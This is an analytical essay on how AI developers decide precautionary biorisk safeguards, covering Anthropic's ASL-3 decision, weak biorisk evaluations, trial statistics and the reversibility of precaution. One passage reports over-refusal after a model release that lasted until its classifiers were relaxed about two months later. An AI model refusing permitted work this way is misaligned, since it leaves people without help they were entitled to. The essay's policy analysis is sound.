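In the meantime, developers have to decide which safeguards to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated a package of stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described this as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Under this approach, a developer applies the safeguards unless it has evidence that the model is safe, rather than waiting for evidence that it is dangerous.

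Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined whether such tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs make biological weapons. If the tests measure it poorly, they give equally weak support for claims that a model is dangerous and claims that it is safe.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a negative result may be only weak evidence that a model has no effect. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model doubles the odds of success and a 50% chance that it has no effect. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting the doubling would miss it 64% of the time. If the model had no effect, the trial would find no significant effect about 95% of the time. After a result that isn't significant, the evaluator should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%.

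Good trials also take too long to guide the release of the models they test, and their results often arrive after a newer model has replaced the one tested. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released two newer versions of Opus.

Precaution also has drawbacks, such as the over-refusal that followed the release of Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can learn little about a model's actual abilities from a precautionary label, because it covers both models that are probably dangerous and models that the developer merely can't prove safe.

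Such a label can also become permanent by default. Anthropic described its 2025 decision as provisional, but in April 2026 it still treated its lower biological threshold as passed. Better tests might have justified the decision or allowed Anthropic to reverse it, but a developer that already has the safeguards in place has less reason to run those tests.

Whether to wait should depend on how easily the developer can correct a mistake. Anthropic was able to relax Fable 5's classifiers within about two months, so the drawbacks of excessive caution were temporary. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them if a later trial finds substantial uplift. Precaution is therefore easiest to defend before an open-weight release and harder to defend as a reason to halt development, since a halt would delay useful research. OpenAI promises to halt development only at its Critical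 threshold.

Developers could limit the burden of precautions by stating what evidence would end them. For example, a developer could promise to review its safeguards after an independent trial large enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The developer would also have to specify the success rate without AI, since a doubling from 0.025% calls for a different response than a doubling from 20%.
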